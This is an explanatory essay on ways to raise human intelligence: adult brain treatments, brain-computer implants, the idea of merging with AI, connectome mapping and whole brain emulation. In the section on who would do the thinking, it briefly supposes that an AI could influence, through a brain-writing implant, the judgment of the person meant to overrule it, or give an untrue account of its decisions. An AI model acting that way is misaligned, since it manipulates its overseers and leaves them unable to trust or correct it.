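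One proposal is to make parts of the adult brain childlike again. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, suggests looking for the chemical signals that control childhood learning and giving them to adults. He doubts this would work, because an adult may have permanently lost some long-range connections. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026), he adds that loosening the brain's structure on a large scale could damage what a person has learned or cause mental illness.

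Getting anything into the brain is also difficult. The lining of its blood vessels keeps out most large molecules, and surgeons have to open the skull to place implants or cells. Benson-Tilsen's overview also covers the possibility of transplanting more than 100 million lab-grown neurons. Scientists have transplanted human brain tissue into newborn rats, where it matured and joined working circuits, but adult brains, unlike those of newborns, have mostly stopped forming connections.

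Evolution provides another reason to expect no easy gains. If a small chemical change made people cleverer with no drawbacks, natural selection would probably have made it already. Benson-Tilsen calls this Algernon's law. It has exceptions, because some changes that would have harmed our ancestors do little harm today. A brain that used more energy would have been dangerous in a famine, but matters little to someone with a reliable supply of food. The law still suggests that a drug that simply strengthens an existing signal will usually have a drawback, as stimulants seem to.

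Scientists also have little data on which changes to the adult brain would help. Genetic studies can compare the DNA and test scores of huge numbers of people because genes vary naturally, but nobody has altered adult brains in thousands of ways and recorded the results. Animal experiments can test whether a treatment is safe, but there is no good animal measure of the kind of intelligence people need for research.

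### Decades of experiments, or months

Benson-Tilsen, in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), concludes from these obstacles that a method for greatly raising adult intelligence may take decades to develop. Researchers don't know what to change, so they would have to try something, wait, learn from the result and try again. Each new treatment could take months or years to develop, and its effects might take further years to appear, because a person with a more capable brain would still need time to develop better ways of thinking. Ten such rounds of two years each would take 20 years. He is comparing adult methods with reprogenetics, his term for choosing or changing the genes of future children, which he promotes professionally. He also wants to produce many people at the level of today's rarest geniuses, and a treatment that added only ten IQ points might come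 much sooner.

A commenter on the essay replied that tests on adults give results much faster than anything involving children, and that adults can consent. At six months a round, the same ten rounds would take five years. Large gains would also be easier to detect, since a trial needs roughly 400 people per group to reliably detect a gain of 0.2 SD, but only about 17 per group for a gain of a full SD. If a drug or a form of stimulation had an effect that large, even the small trials of the past twenty years should have revealed it. Benson-Tilsen complains that a year's work with one volunteer yields a single data point, but this matters less if the effect is large, because a few dozen volunteers would be enough.

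Quick tests can reject bad ideas, but researchers still have to find a good one. Scientists discovered in 1929 that amphetamine promotes wakefulness, and after almost a century of experience with stimulants they still have no drug that clearly raises healthy people's general ability. But most of that research aimed to treat illness or to measure the side benefits of existing medicines. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a web page seeking researchers and funders, notes that little work addresses the technical challenge of raising intelligence directly.

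Nobody has run a large program with that aim. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, planned to give $2–4 million to human enhancement and empowerment projects of all kinds. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably leave genetics to join an adult program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A program that large could pursue several approaches at once, which would improve the odds that one of them worked. But it could not do much to shorten the rounds within each approach if the brain needs a year or more to show the effect.

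## Brain-computer interfaces and the proposal to merge with AI

A brain-computer interface (BCI) links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. Unlike drugs and brain training, which are meant to make the brain itself work better, a BCI leaves the brain much as it was and adds a machine that engineers can keep improving. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whose companies develop AI, have each co-founded a BCI company and suggested that people merge with smarter machines to cope with them.

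### From an attempted word to text on a screen

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. When a paralyzed person tries to move a hand or say a word, the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, still produces much the same pulses as it did before the paralysis. An implant picks up these pulses through electrodes and sends them to a computer. Newer implants send them by radio.

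The computer needs a decoder, a program that turns the pulses into words. Researchers show the participant sentences and ask them to try to say each one. Since the researchers know the sentence, they can train a neural network to match patterns of pulses with phonemes, the sounds that make up words. News India Times' *She lost her voice* describes an implant that detects an attempted "p" in the motor cortex of a woman whose mouth can no longer form the sound clearly. A language model then assembles the phonemes into likely words. If the network gives "pat" a 55% chance and "bat" 45%, and the sentence so far is "the baseball player swung his", the language model will choose "bat".

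Cursor control works similarly. The participant tries to move a hand, and the decoder turns the pulses into a direction and a speed. According to Neuralink's account in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), people stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes, and the cursor goes where they want.

Some devices also stimulate the brain. The German company CorTec makes an implant that records activity, interprets it and responds with electrical pulses, which researchers hope will help stroke patients regain the use of an arm. Surgeons in Seattle implanted it in a second patient in February 2026, according to Ta Nea's *Εμφύτευμα τσιπ στον εγκέφαλο* (2026). Stimulating the brain is much less precise than recording from it, because a pulse from one electrode activates many neurons at once, regardless of their function.

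### Four ways to reach the neurons

The closer an electrode sits to a neuron, the more detail it picks up, but the more tissue it disturbs.

| Approach | Position | What it detects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating electrodes | Inside the cortex | Pulses from individual neurons | Displaces and damages tissue |
| Surface electrodes | On the brain, under the skull | Combined activity of many neurons | Less detail, and still needs open surgery |
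| Blood-vessel electrodes | In a vein next to the motor cortex | Combined activity, through the vessel wall | Few electrodes, in few places |
| Ultrasound | Outside the brain, sometimes outside the skull | Changes in blood flow that follow neural activity | Blood flow lags behind neurons by a second or more |

Penetrating electrodes have given the best results, but they may be hard to scale. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* points out that today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record, so nobody could safely insert millions of them. To avoid this problem, a patent that Neuralink received on November 17, 2026 describes laying lab-grown neurons on the surface of the brain, where they would grow into it. The device would read these neurons with a camera or electrodes and write to them with light (Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface*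 (2026)).

A blood-vessel implant avoids open brain surgery. A doctor inserts a mesh tube through the jugular vein in the neck and guides it to a vein beside the motor cortex. Synchron, which makes the implant, found no serious device-related harm after 12 months in its American trial, according to Healio's *No serious adverse events reported with Synchron brain-computer interface at 12 months* (2024). It is too early to say which approach is safest. In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the evidence on all three types of electrode and found that the patient groups were small and sometimes overlapped, and that long-term follow-up was incomplete.

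### What implants have achieved so far

The fastest progress has been in speech. Most participants had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles.

| Year | Participant | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Woman with ALS | Penetrating | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| 2023 | Woman paralyzed by a stroke | Surface | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
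| 2024 | Man with ALS | Penetrating | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| 2026 | The same man, at home | Penetrating | 125,000 | 56 | Under 1% in formal tests |

The first row comes from *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023). Its participant communicated 3.4 times as fast as the previous record, and the error rate fell to 9.1% when the vocabulary was limited to 50 words. Sean Metzger and colleagues (2023) reported the surface-electrode result.

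Accuracy improved the next year. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024) reports that a man with 256 implanted electrodes reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary on the first day of use, after 30 minutes of training. On the second day, after another 1.4 hours of training, he reached 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Accuracy later rose to 97.5% and remained at that level more than eight months after surgery.

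He then used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. He rated 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct. The 99% accuracy comes from tests in which he read words off a screen. The result is impressive, but it comes from one man, and his 56 words a minute is about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation.

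Surface electrodes pick up less detail but can be very stable. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a participant with ALS operated a computer with six spoken commands for three months. The decoder's median accuracy was about 91% without retraining.

More recently, researchers have tried to produce a voice directly instead of text. In November 2026, a team at the University of California, Davis reported a system with a 10-millisecond delay, and a 58-year-old former singer used an implant to sing a scale. Reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%, but outside experts said the method still needs real-time tests (The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026)).

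Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so a correct click on one of 1,024 squares conveys 10 bits. Neuralink says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse. By January 2026, several of its participants had reached that range, and one had passed 10 in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These are the company's own figures, as Tesla Mag notes, but they suggest that the best implants now let a paralyzed person control a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person with a mouse.

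### The companies in late 2026

Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016, is the furthest along of the American companies. On January 28, 2024, a surgeon removed a disc of skull from Noland Arbaugh, a 29-year-old paralyzed from the neck down, and a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex (Vance, *The Merge*). Some of the threads slipped out within weeks, and Neuralink had to change the decoder to restore his control of the cursor. By November 2026 the company had worked with more than 30 participants. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). People with ALS may be eligible. Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length, and the implant remains experimental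 (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*).

Ten people in the United States and Australia received Synchron's first implant and used it to send messages, browse the web and shop. In spring 2026 the company began testing a wireless version, then paused the trial because of a fault in the lead that carries signals from the implant to its electronics. According to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), the company says the pause was voluntary and that it found no safety problem. Synchron is also developing a different device that would go "beyond blood vessels".

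Paradromics, a Texas company, carried out its first long-term implantation in June 2026, in the Michigan woman whose attempted "p" its device detected. The implant has more than 400 electrodes. Paradromics (2026) announced in October that she now holds conversations through a synthesized voice, sends texts and makes phone calls. The trial is an early feasibility study at three hospitals, and the company will follow her for six years. In its June announcement, the company also promised that the same platform would eventually power ["direct AI interaction"].

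Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to avoid electrodes. It raised $252 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI (The Decoder, *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*), and plans to use ultrasound to reach more neurons with less invasive devices. It hopes to connect to neurons through molecules, and to expand healthy people's abilities as well as treat disease. A product could take years or decades (UNIAN, *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*). A smaller company, Bridge Neurotech, raised $13.5 million in October to read the brain by ultrasound without surgery (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*).

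China had at least three implant programs by 2025. Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle had placed eight electrodes on the membrane around a paralyzed man's brain, which let him grasp objects with a powered glove. A Beijing institute was testing a surface implant with 128 channels. In Shanghai, a man who had lost all four limbs received thin penetrating electrodes in March 2025 and soon played chess and racing games. These trials, like the American ones, aimed to help patients. In 2025 the Chinese government set targets of technical breakthroughs by 2027 and internationally competitive companies by 2030.

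### The argument for a faster link

Musk has argued since about 2016 that a person with a phone is already part machine, but that the connection is very slow, especially when the person is typing with their thumbs. In his view, as AI speeds up, people who communicate at that rate will become irrelevant to it. He thinks a much faster link would let a person use AI almost as an extra layer of their own brain, so that improving AI would also improve the person. Neuralink has described its goal as symbiosis with AI.

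Altman reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote in 2017 that humans might merge with AI between 2025 and 2075, and that this was probably the best outcome for humanity in an age of superintelligent AI.

This proposal has an advantage over other kinds of enhancement because a link to AI would become more useful as AI improved. But the proposal works only if the speed of the link is what holds people back.

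### Ten bits per second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister questioned that assumption in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimated that people express about 10 bits of information per second in typing, speaking, playing games and other activities. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that they counted only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

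Speech is not much faster. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the choice of words. The same one-bit estimate gives 13 bits per second for ordinary conversation at 160 words a minute, and about 5 for the man using his implant at home. A better device could still help him, but a healthy person already talks at 13 bits per second.

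Information enters the brain much faster than it leaves. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses take in around a billion bits per second. People read at only about 240 words a minute, or 20 bits per second, because they have to understand each sentence before the next one is useful. The eye is already a fast connection from computer to brain, so a second one would not obviously help.

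If thinking is the bottleneck, a faster channel saves only the time a person spends transmitting. The man in the home trial communicated 1.96 million words. At 56 words a minute, that took about 580 hours, or 15% of the time he used the system. Doubling his speed would have saved less than 8% of that time, and even instant transmission would have saved only 15%. Faster speech might also have led him to say more, so the time saved doesn't fully measure its value to him. But he depends on the implant to speak, and a healthy researcher who can talk and type would save less.

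Research decisions are an even clearer case. Suppose a scientist spends three weeks deciding which of eight experiments to run. Communicating the choice takes three bits, or 0.3 seconds at 10 bits per second. An implant a thousand times as fast would save about 0.3 seconds over the three weeks.

Paradromics has tested its device at far higher rates. Its *Clinical Study* reports a record of more than 200 bits per second, about five times the company's figure for speech. Its engineers measured this by playing sequences of tones to sheep and decoding activity in the part of the brain that processes sound. The result shows how much information the electrodes can collect, but not how fast an animal or a person can decide what to express. If a person can supply only 10 bits per second, 95% of a 200-bit-per-second channel would go unused, though the spare capacity could still make decoding more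 reliable.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski dispute the estimate, objecting that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the nervous system's neurons. They may well be right, but a link that carried every muscle correction would provide little that an AI collaborator could use. For merging with AI, a more serious objection is that every measurement so far comes from people acting through their bodies. The brain might form plans or meanings faster than the mouth and hands can express them, and Jiang accepts that this is an open question. No implant has yet been fast enough to settle it, but current evidence suggests that the bottleneck is thinking rather than expression.

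### Restoring a function or adding one

Regaining speech at 56 words a minute is an enormous gain for a paralyzed person, but a healthy person would be undergoing brain surgery to communicate at a third of their present speed. No published trial has shown that an implant makes a healthy person think, remember or communicate better than they could without it. UNIAN reports that Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, so the first direct evidence may be several years away.

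The closest results come from patients who already had electrodes in their brains for epilepsy treatment. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded activity in the hippocampus, which helps form memories, while patients looked at images. They then stimulated it with patterns modeled on those that had accompanied successful recall, and memory improved by about 35%. Youssef Ezzyat and colleagues (2018) improved word recall by 15% by stimulating the brain when it seemed unlikely to store a word. Epilepsy often damages memory, so these devices may have repaired a deficit. Remembering more words from a list is also very different from solving harder problems.

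Supporters of merging can reply that a link's main benefit wouldn't be speed, because it might give people a larger memory or kinds of processing that no brain has. Memory is the easier case, since people already store facts in computers. An implant could make looking up a fact feel like remembering it, which would save seconds each time. To be worth much more, it would have to put knowledge into a form that the brain could combine with everything else the person knows, and nobody knows how to do that.

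Skills raise the same difficulty. Jiang argues that copying brain activity from one pianist to another would fail unless the activity matched the second pianist's hands, muscle control and past practice. Stimulation might speed up learning, but the learner would still have to practice. His argument concerns physical skills and leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas directly into the brain.

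Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote the overview of amplification methods, sees a similar obstacle to adding new kinds of processing to a brain. Programmers don't know what computation would be useful to it, so they don't know what to connect it to. He finds it more promising to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons already organize themselves around one another's signals. The links could join distant regions of one brain, or two people's brains.

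Benson-Tilsen estimates that linking regions of one brain would take more than a million connections to have a major effect on problem-solving, while current implants provide fewer than 10,000. Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, so reaching a million would take ten doublings. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Ten doublings would take 70 years at that pace, or 20 years if the number doubled every two years. Linking two people might need only a hundredth as many connections, which could be feasible much sooner, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would greatly improve their thinking.

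### Who would do the thinking

Even a perfect link might leave the person with little to do. Suppose a person and an AI together face 1,000 decisions an hour. If the person needs ten seconds to judge each one, they can judge 360, and the AI has to make the other 640 alone. If a later AI raises the number to 10,000 decisions an hour, the person's share falls from 36% to 3.6%. The pair could wait for the person to approve every decision, but then they would make only 360 an hour, however good the AI became. A rival who let the AI decide alone would overtake them.

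In speech implants, a language model already does a small part of the work by helping to choose the words. Users know what they meant to say, so they can reject a wrong sentence. That check is much weaker when the AI proposes a chip design or a proof that the user could not have produced.

The person could instead set goals and review only the most important decisions, as the head of a large organization does. This is a reasonable way to stay in charge, but it doesn't require an implant, because people can give instructions and veto plans by keyboard or voice. The person does need to be able to tell which decisions matter and whether the AI's account of them is true. An implant that also wrote to the brain could make that harder, because the AI might influence the judgment of the person meant to overrule it.

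## Neuroscience: brain mapping, brain emulation and ideas for AI

Nobody can yet write knowledge into a brain, partly because nobody knows how the brain stores it. Some neuroscientists hope to find out by mapping how neurons connect. A complete map of these connections is called a connectome. With much more knowledge, a connectome might allow whole brain emulation, the copying of a person's brain into software. A connectome might also give AI companies ideas for better machines, in which case brain research would bring AGI closer.

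### Slicing, imaging, tracing and proofreading

Making a connectome destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice, and software stacks the pictures into a three-dimensional image. Neural networks then follow each neuron's branches from slice to slice and mark the synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another.

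The tracing software sometimes fuses two neurons into one or loses track of a branch, so people have to check the results. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers did this for the first map of an adult fruit fly's brain, according to Troitsky Variant's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026). Other software predicts from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it contacts.

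*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. Proofreading took about 44 person-years. The finished map includes essentially every neuron, but only 40% of the detected connections have both ends on a proofread neuron. Most of the others lead to small fragments that nobody has joined to a cell. Strong links between neurons consist of many synapses, so most of them still appear in the map, but weak ones may be missing.

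| Tissue | Neurons | Published | How complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 1986 | Whole nervous system |
| Female fly | 139,255 | 2024 | Whole brain |
| Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | 2024 | Under a millionth of the brain; 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 2025 | 0.2% of the brain; few neurons proofread |
| Male fly | 166,700 | September 2026 | Whole brain and nerve cord |

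The mouse and human figures come from *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent review of the field. The last row comes from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), which describes the male map as the largest whole-brain connectome so far. *Nature* published an earlier map of a whole fly nervous system on June 8, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The next maps will be of zebrafish larvae, which have about 100,000 neurons. Several groups have already imaged their brains and are still proofreading the data.

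### From a fly to a human brain

| | Male fly | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 166,700 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Image data | About 0.16 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes | 2–2.8 million petabytes |
| Proofreading at the male fly's rate | 44 person-years | 18,500 person-years | 23 million person-years |
| Cost at $100 per neuron | $17 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
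| Cost at $1 per neuron | $170,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |

A human brain has about 516,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system. Human neurons are also bigger and farther apart, so images of the whole brain would take up roughly ten million times as much storage. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the human brain's images to around 20,000 petabytes.

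Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the roundworm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their review, shows the cost falling toward $1 by 2030 and uses budget thresholds of $1 billion for a whole mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one.

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have dropped quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, expected proofreading alone to cost $7–21 billion and the whole project to take up to 17 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, a co-author of the review, now describes a way to map one in about five years for $100 million. His estimate depends on three new techniques. A swelling gel enlarges the tissue twentyfold, so that ordinary light microscopes can image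 it. Protein "barcodes" give each neuron its own color, which makes its scattered pieces easy to match. A tracing program from Google does much of the proofreading.

Mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion if the cost per neuron matched Schons's estimate for a mouse, or $200–280 billion if the cost rose with the amount of data. Governments have paid for projects of that size, but both figures extrapolate from a mouse map that nobody has made. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimeters, which is 2–3% of a mouse brain.

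### What a map leaves out

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps toward copying a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). They distinguished a simulation, which gives the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that generate them. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

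The 2008 roadmap estimated that simulating a human brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2022. Brain data have improved more slowly than hardware, because a wiring map lacks most of the information needed to build a working copy of a brain.

The simplest way to make a map run is to treat each neuron as a leaky container that fills with input and fires when it is full:

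τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

*V* is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage, *I* is the input from other neurons, and τ is the time the charge takes to leak away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The standard fly model calculates the effect of one neuron on another by multiplying the number of synapses between them by +1 if they excite or −1 if they inhibit, and then by a constant *k* that is the same for the whole brain. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the modelers chose *k* by trial and error and gave every neuron the same threshold and timing.

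Suppose a neuron receives 30 synapses from an excitatory neighbor and 20 from an inhibitory one. When both neighbors fire, the model, which gives every synapse the same strength *k*, calculates a net push of +10*k*, so the neuron may fire too. But if each inhibitory synapse is really twice as strong as an excitatory one, the net push is −10*k* and the neuron stays silent, even though the map looks the same.

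Learning is even harder to emulate. A connectome records the brain's wiring at one moment, but experience changes that wiring according to rules that biologists only partly know. An emulation without those rules could not form new memories. No one can yet read existing memories from a connectome either. Carboncopies, a foundation that supports emulation research, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from static brain data. Hormones and other slow chemical signals also change how circuits behave, and most models omit them.

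Finally, researchers need a way to check the copy, ideally by comparing its activity with recordings from the same brain. Recordings from another animal aren't a adequate substitute, since up to half of the synaptic connections can differ even between two roundworms of the same age. But no one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, fast enough to catch each pulse. In zebrafish larvae, researchers can record activity in about 80% of the brain roughly once a second, which is too slow for neurons that fire dozens of times a second. The record in mice is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain.

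A copy of a human brain would be much harder to check. Surgeons can record from only a tiny sample of a living person's neurons, and the scan then destroys the brain. Modelers would have to infer how each cell behaved from its structure and molecules, which nobody can do reliably even in a worm. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning how to do this in worms, fish and flies first.

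### What the fly simulations reproduce

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the female fly map using the simple rules above. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread in a few steps to MN9, the neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. A real fly also extends the tube when it touches something sweet. The model predicted which neurons in between should take part, and experimenters tested the predictions by using light to activate those neurons in live flies. Some predictions were right and others wrong, according to Troitsky Variant. The results are evidence that wiring alone explains part of a reflex. A similar test worked for grooming, in which a fly cleans dust off its antennae.

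In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Shiu is now head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video showed a virtual insect walking toward food, cleaning itself and eating. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims than the announcement.

| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
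|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | The measured map |
| Whether they excite or inhibit | Software predictions from images |
| How each neuron fires | One simple rule for all of them |
| Links between brain and body | A few neurons, with the strength of their effects set by hand |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Vision | A separate model, with little effect on behavior so far |
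| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and Eon used only a handful. Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict where the car will go without modeling the engine. This approach leaves out most of the work if the goal is to copy the engine.

Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington published *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd counterexample. They connected a model of the roundworm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly body and trained an extra network to translate between the two. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so a walking fly is poor evidence that the brain model driving it is correct. The reviewers pointed out that the team hadn't tried a random network in place of the worm's. The worm's wiring may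 have helped, because worm circuits already produce rhythms and walking needs a rhythm.

The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used reinforcement learning in the same way, but Eon describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. On either account, training produced the leg movements. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say the result was not a full copy of a fly. The evidence is stronger for the feeding and grooming circuits than for the walking, because Shiu's earlier study compared those circuits with live animals. A useful next test would be to shuffle the connections and see whether the virtual fly still eats.

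The release of the male map in September 2026 led to another round of videos that appeared to show fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find, and most did not run a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

Simulations of larger brains include the neurons but lack a map of their actual connections. In 2025 a team used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons, built from databases of cell types and connections (SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*). In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses,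 a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain. It tested the computers but provides very little evidence about how a person thinks.

In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, trained on data they will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. If the twin only learned to predict the data, it would be a simulation rather than a copy of any person.

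The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts a human brain emulation in a few decades, and Schons gives a similar estimate. The Chinese edition of the review's summary, *大脑模拟现状 2025 速览* (2025), proposes an international consortium to emulate a human brain for $10 billion or more, but not for at least ten years. Fewer than 500 people worldwide now work directly on emulation, so more money could speed it up considerably. AI, which already does most of the tracing, could also speed it up. But an AI able to solve the remaining biological problems in a few years might already be close to AGI.

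### What AI has borrowed from the brain

The case that neuroscience speeds up AI starts with artificial neural networks, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based on a simplified neuron in 1943. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an image-recognition program in 1980. The current boom in AI began when one of that program's descendants, a convolutional network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

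Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed reinforcement learning from psychologists' theories of how animals learn from rewards, without any map of the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that some dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. Sutton and Barto's algorithms already used that quantity, so in this case AI research helped to explain the brain. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, about four decades after the early algorithms.

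Supporters of NeuroAI, a research program that looks to the brain for AI methods, think AI can still learn more from the brain. Anthony Zador and colleagues (2023) argued that AI should learn from how animals perceive and move, abilities that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. These abilities would matter more for HLMI, which includes all physical work, than for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Carlos Ribeiro, whose laboratory helped make the male fly map, suggests in Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* that the fly could inspire AI that needs less energy.

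For AI, the most valuable discovery about the brain may be how it learns from so little data. A child who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 100 million by the age of 14. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, roughly 150,000 times as many. This comparison overstates the child's efficiency, because the child also learns from sight and touch and inherits a brain shaped by evolution. Still, a learning method even a hundred times more efficient could help AI with work for which few examples exist, where today's models are weakest.

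In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that researchers working toward emulation might find such a method first. To copy a brain, they must work out what its parts do, and an AI company could use those findings to build brain-like AI long before anyone had mapped a whole human brain. Bostrom considered this potentially more dangerous than either emulation or AI designed without copying the brain, because brain-like AI would lack an emulated person's human motives and its builders might not understand the parts they had copied. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also opposes research toward emulation, although it accepts that a finished emulation would in a sense be an AGI with mostly human values.

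Recent progress in AI has drawn much less on neuroscience. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, became popular after 2017 largely because it lets many chips work on a text at once. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that more computing power contributed even more to their improvement than better algorithms did. None of the proposed causes of the 2024–2026 acceleration (reasoning training, larger models and AI assistance with research) required a new discovery about the brain.

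The mouse cortex map of 2025 is a good test of the NeuroAI argument, because improving AI was one of its original purposes. The American intelligence agencies' research arm began funding the work in 2016 as Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks. The project produced an excellent map nine years later, but no company has announced a leading model based on its findings. Fly maps seem even less likely to help soon because, as Mineault explains, a fly's abilities depend mostly on wiring that is much the same in every fly, while a mammal's cortex depends far more on learning.

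Brain research therefore probably has little effect on whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2035. Its effect could be larger if AGI is still decades away, or if governments slow AI by limiting computing power. Under such limits, a much more efficient learning method would let developers do more with the chips they were allowed.

### Would an emulated person keep up?

Copying people into software seems to solve the main weakness of human enhancement, which is that AI keeps improving after the treatment ends. An emulated scientist could run faster on better computers, copy herself and perhaps adjust her own mind.

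But an emulated person would be an expensive worker. The Fudan simulation used 14,000 chips and ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so running it in real time would take about 1.7 million chips if speed rose in proportion to their number. Better software could greatly reduce that number. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons takes 15–30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the large AI chips available in 2025. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, one emulated person would cost $9,000 to $18,000 an hour, and a model with more biological detail would cost more.

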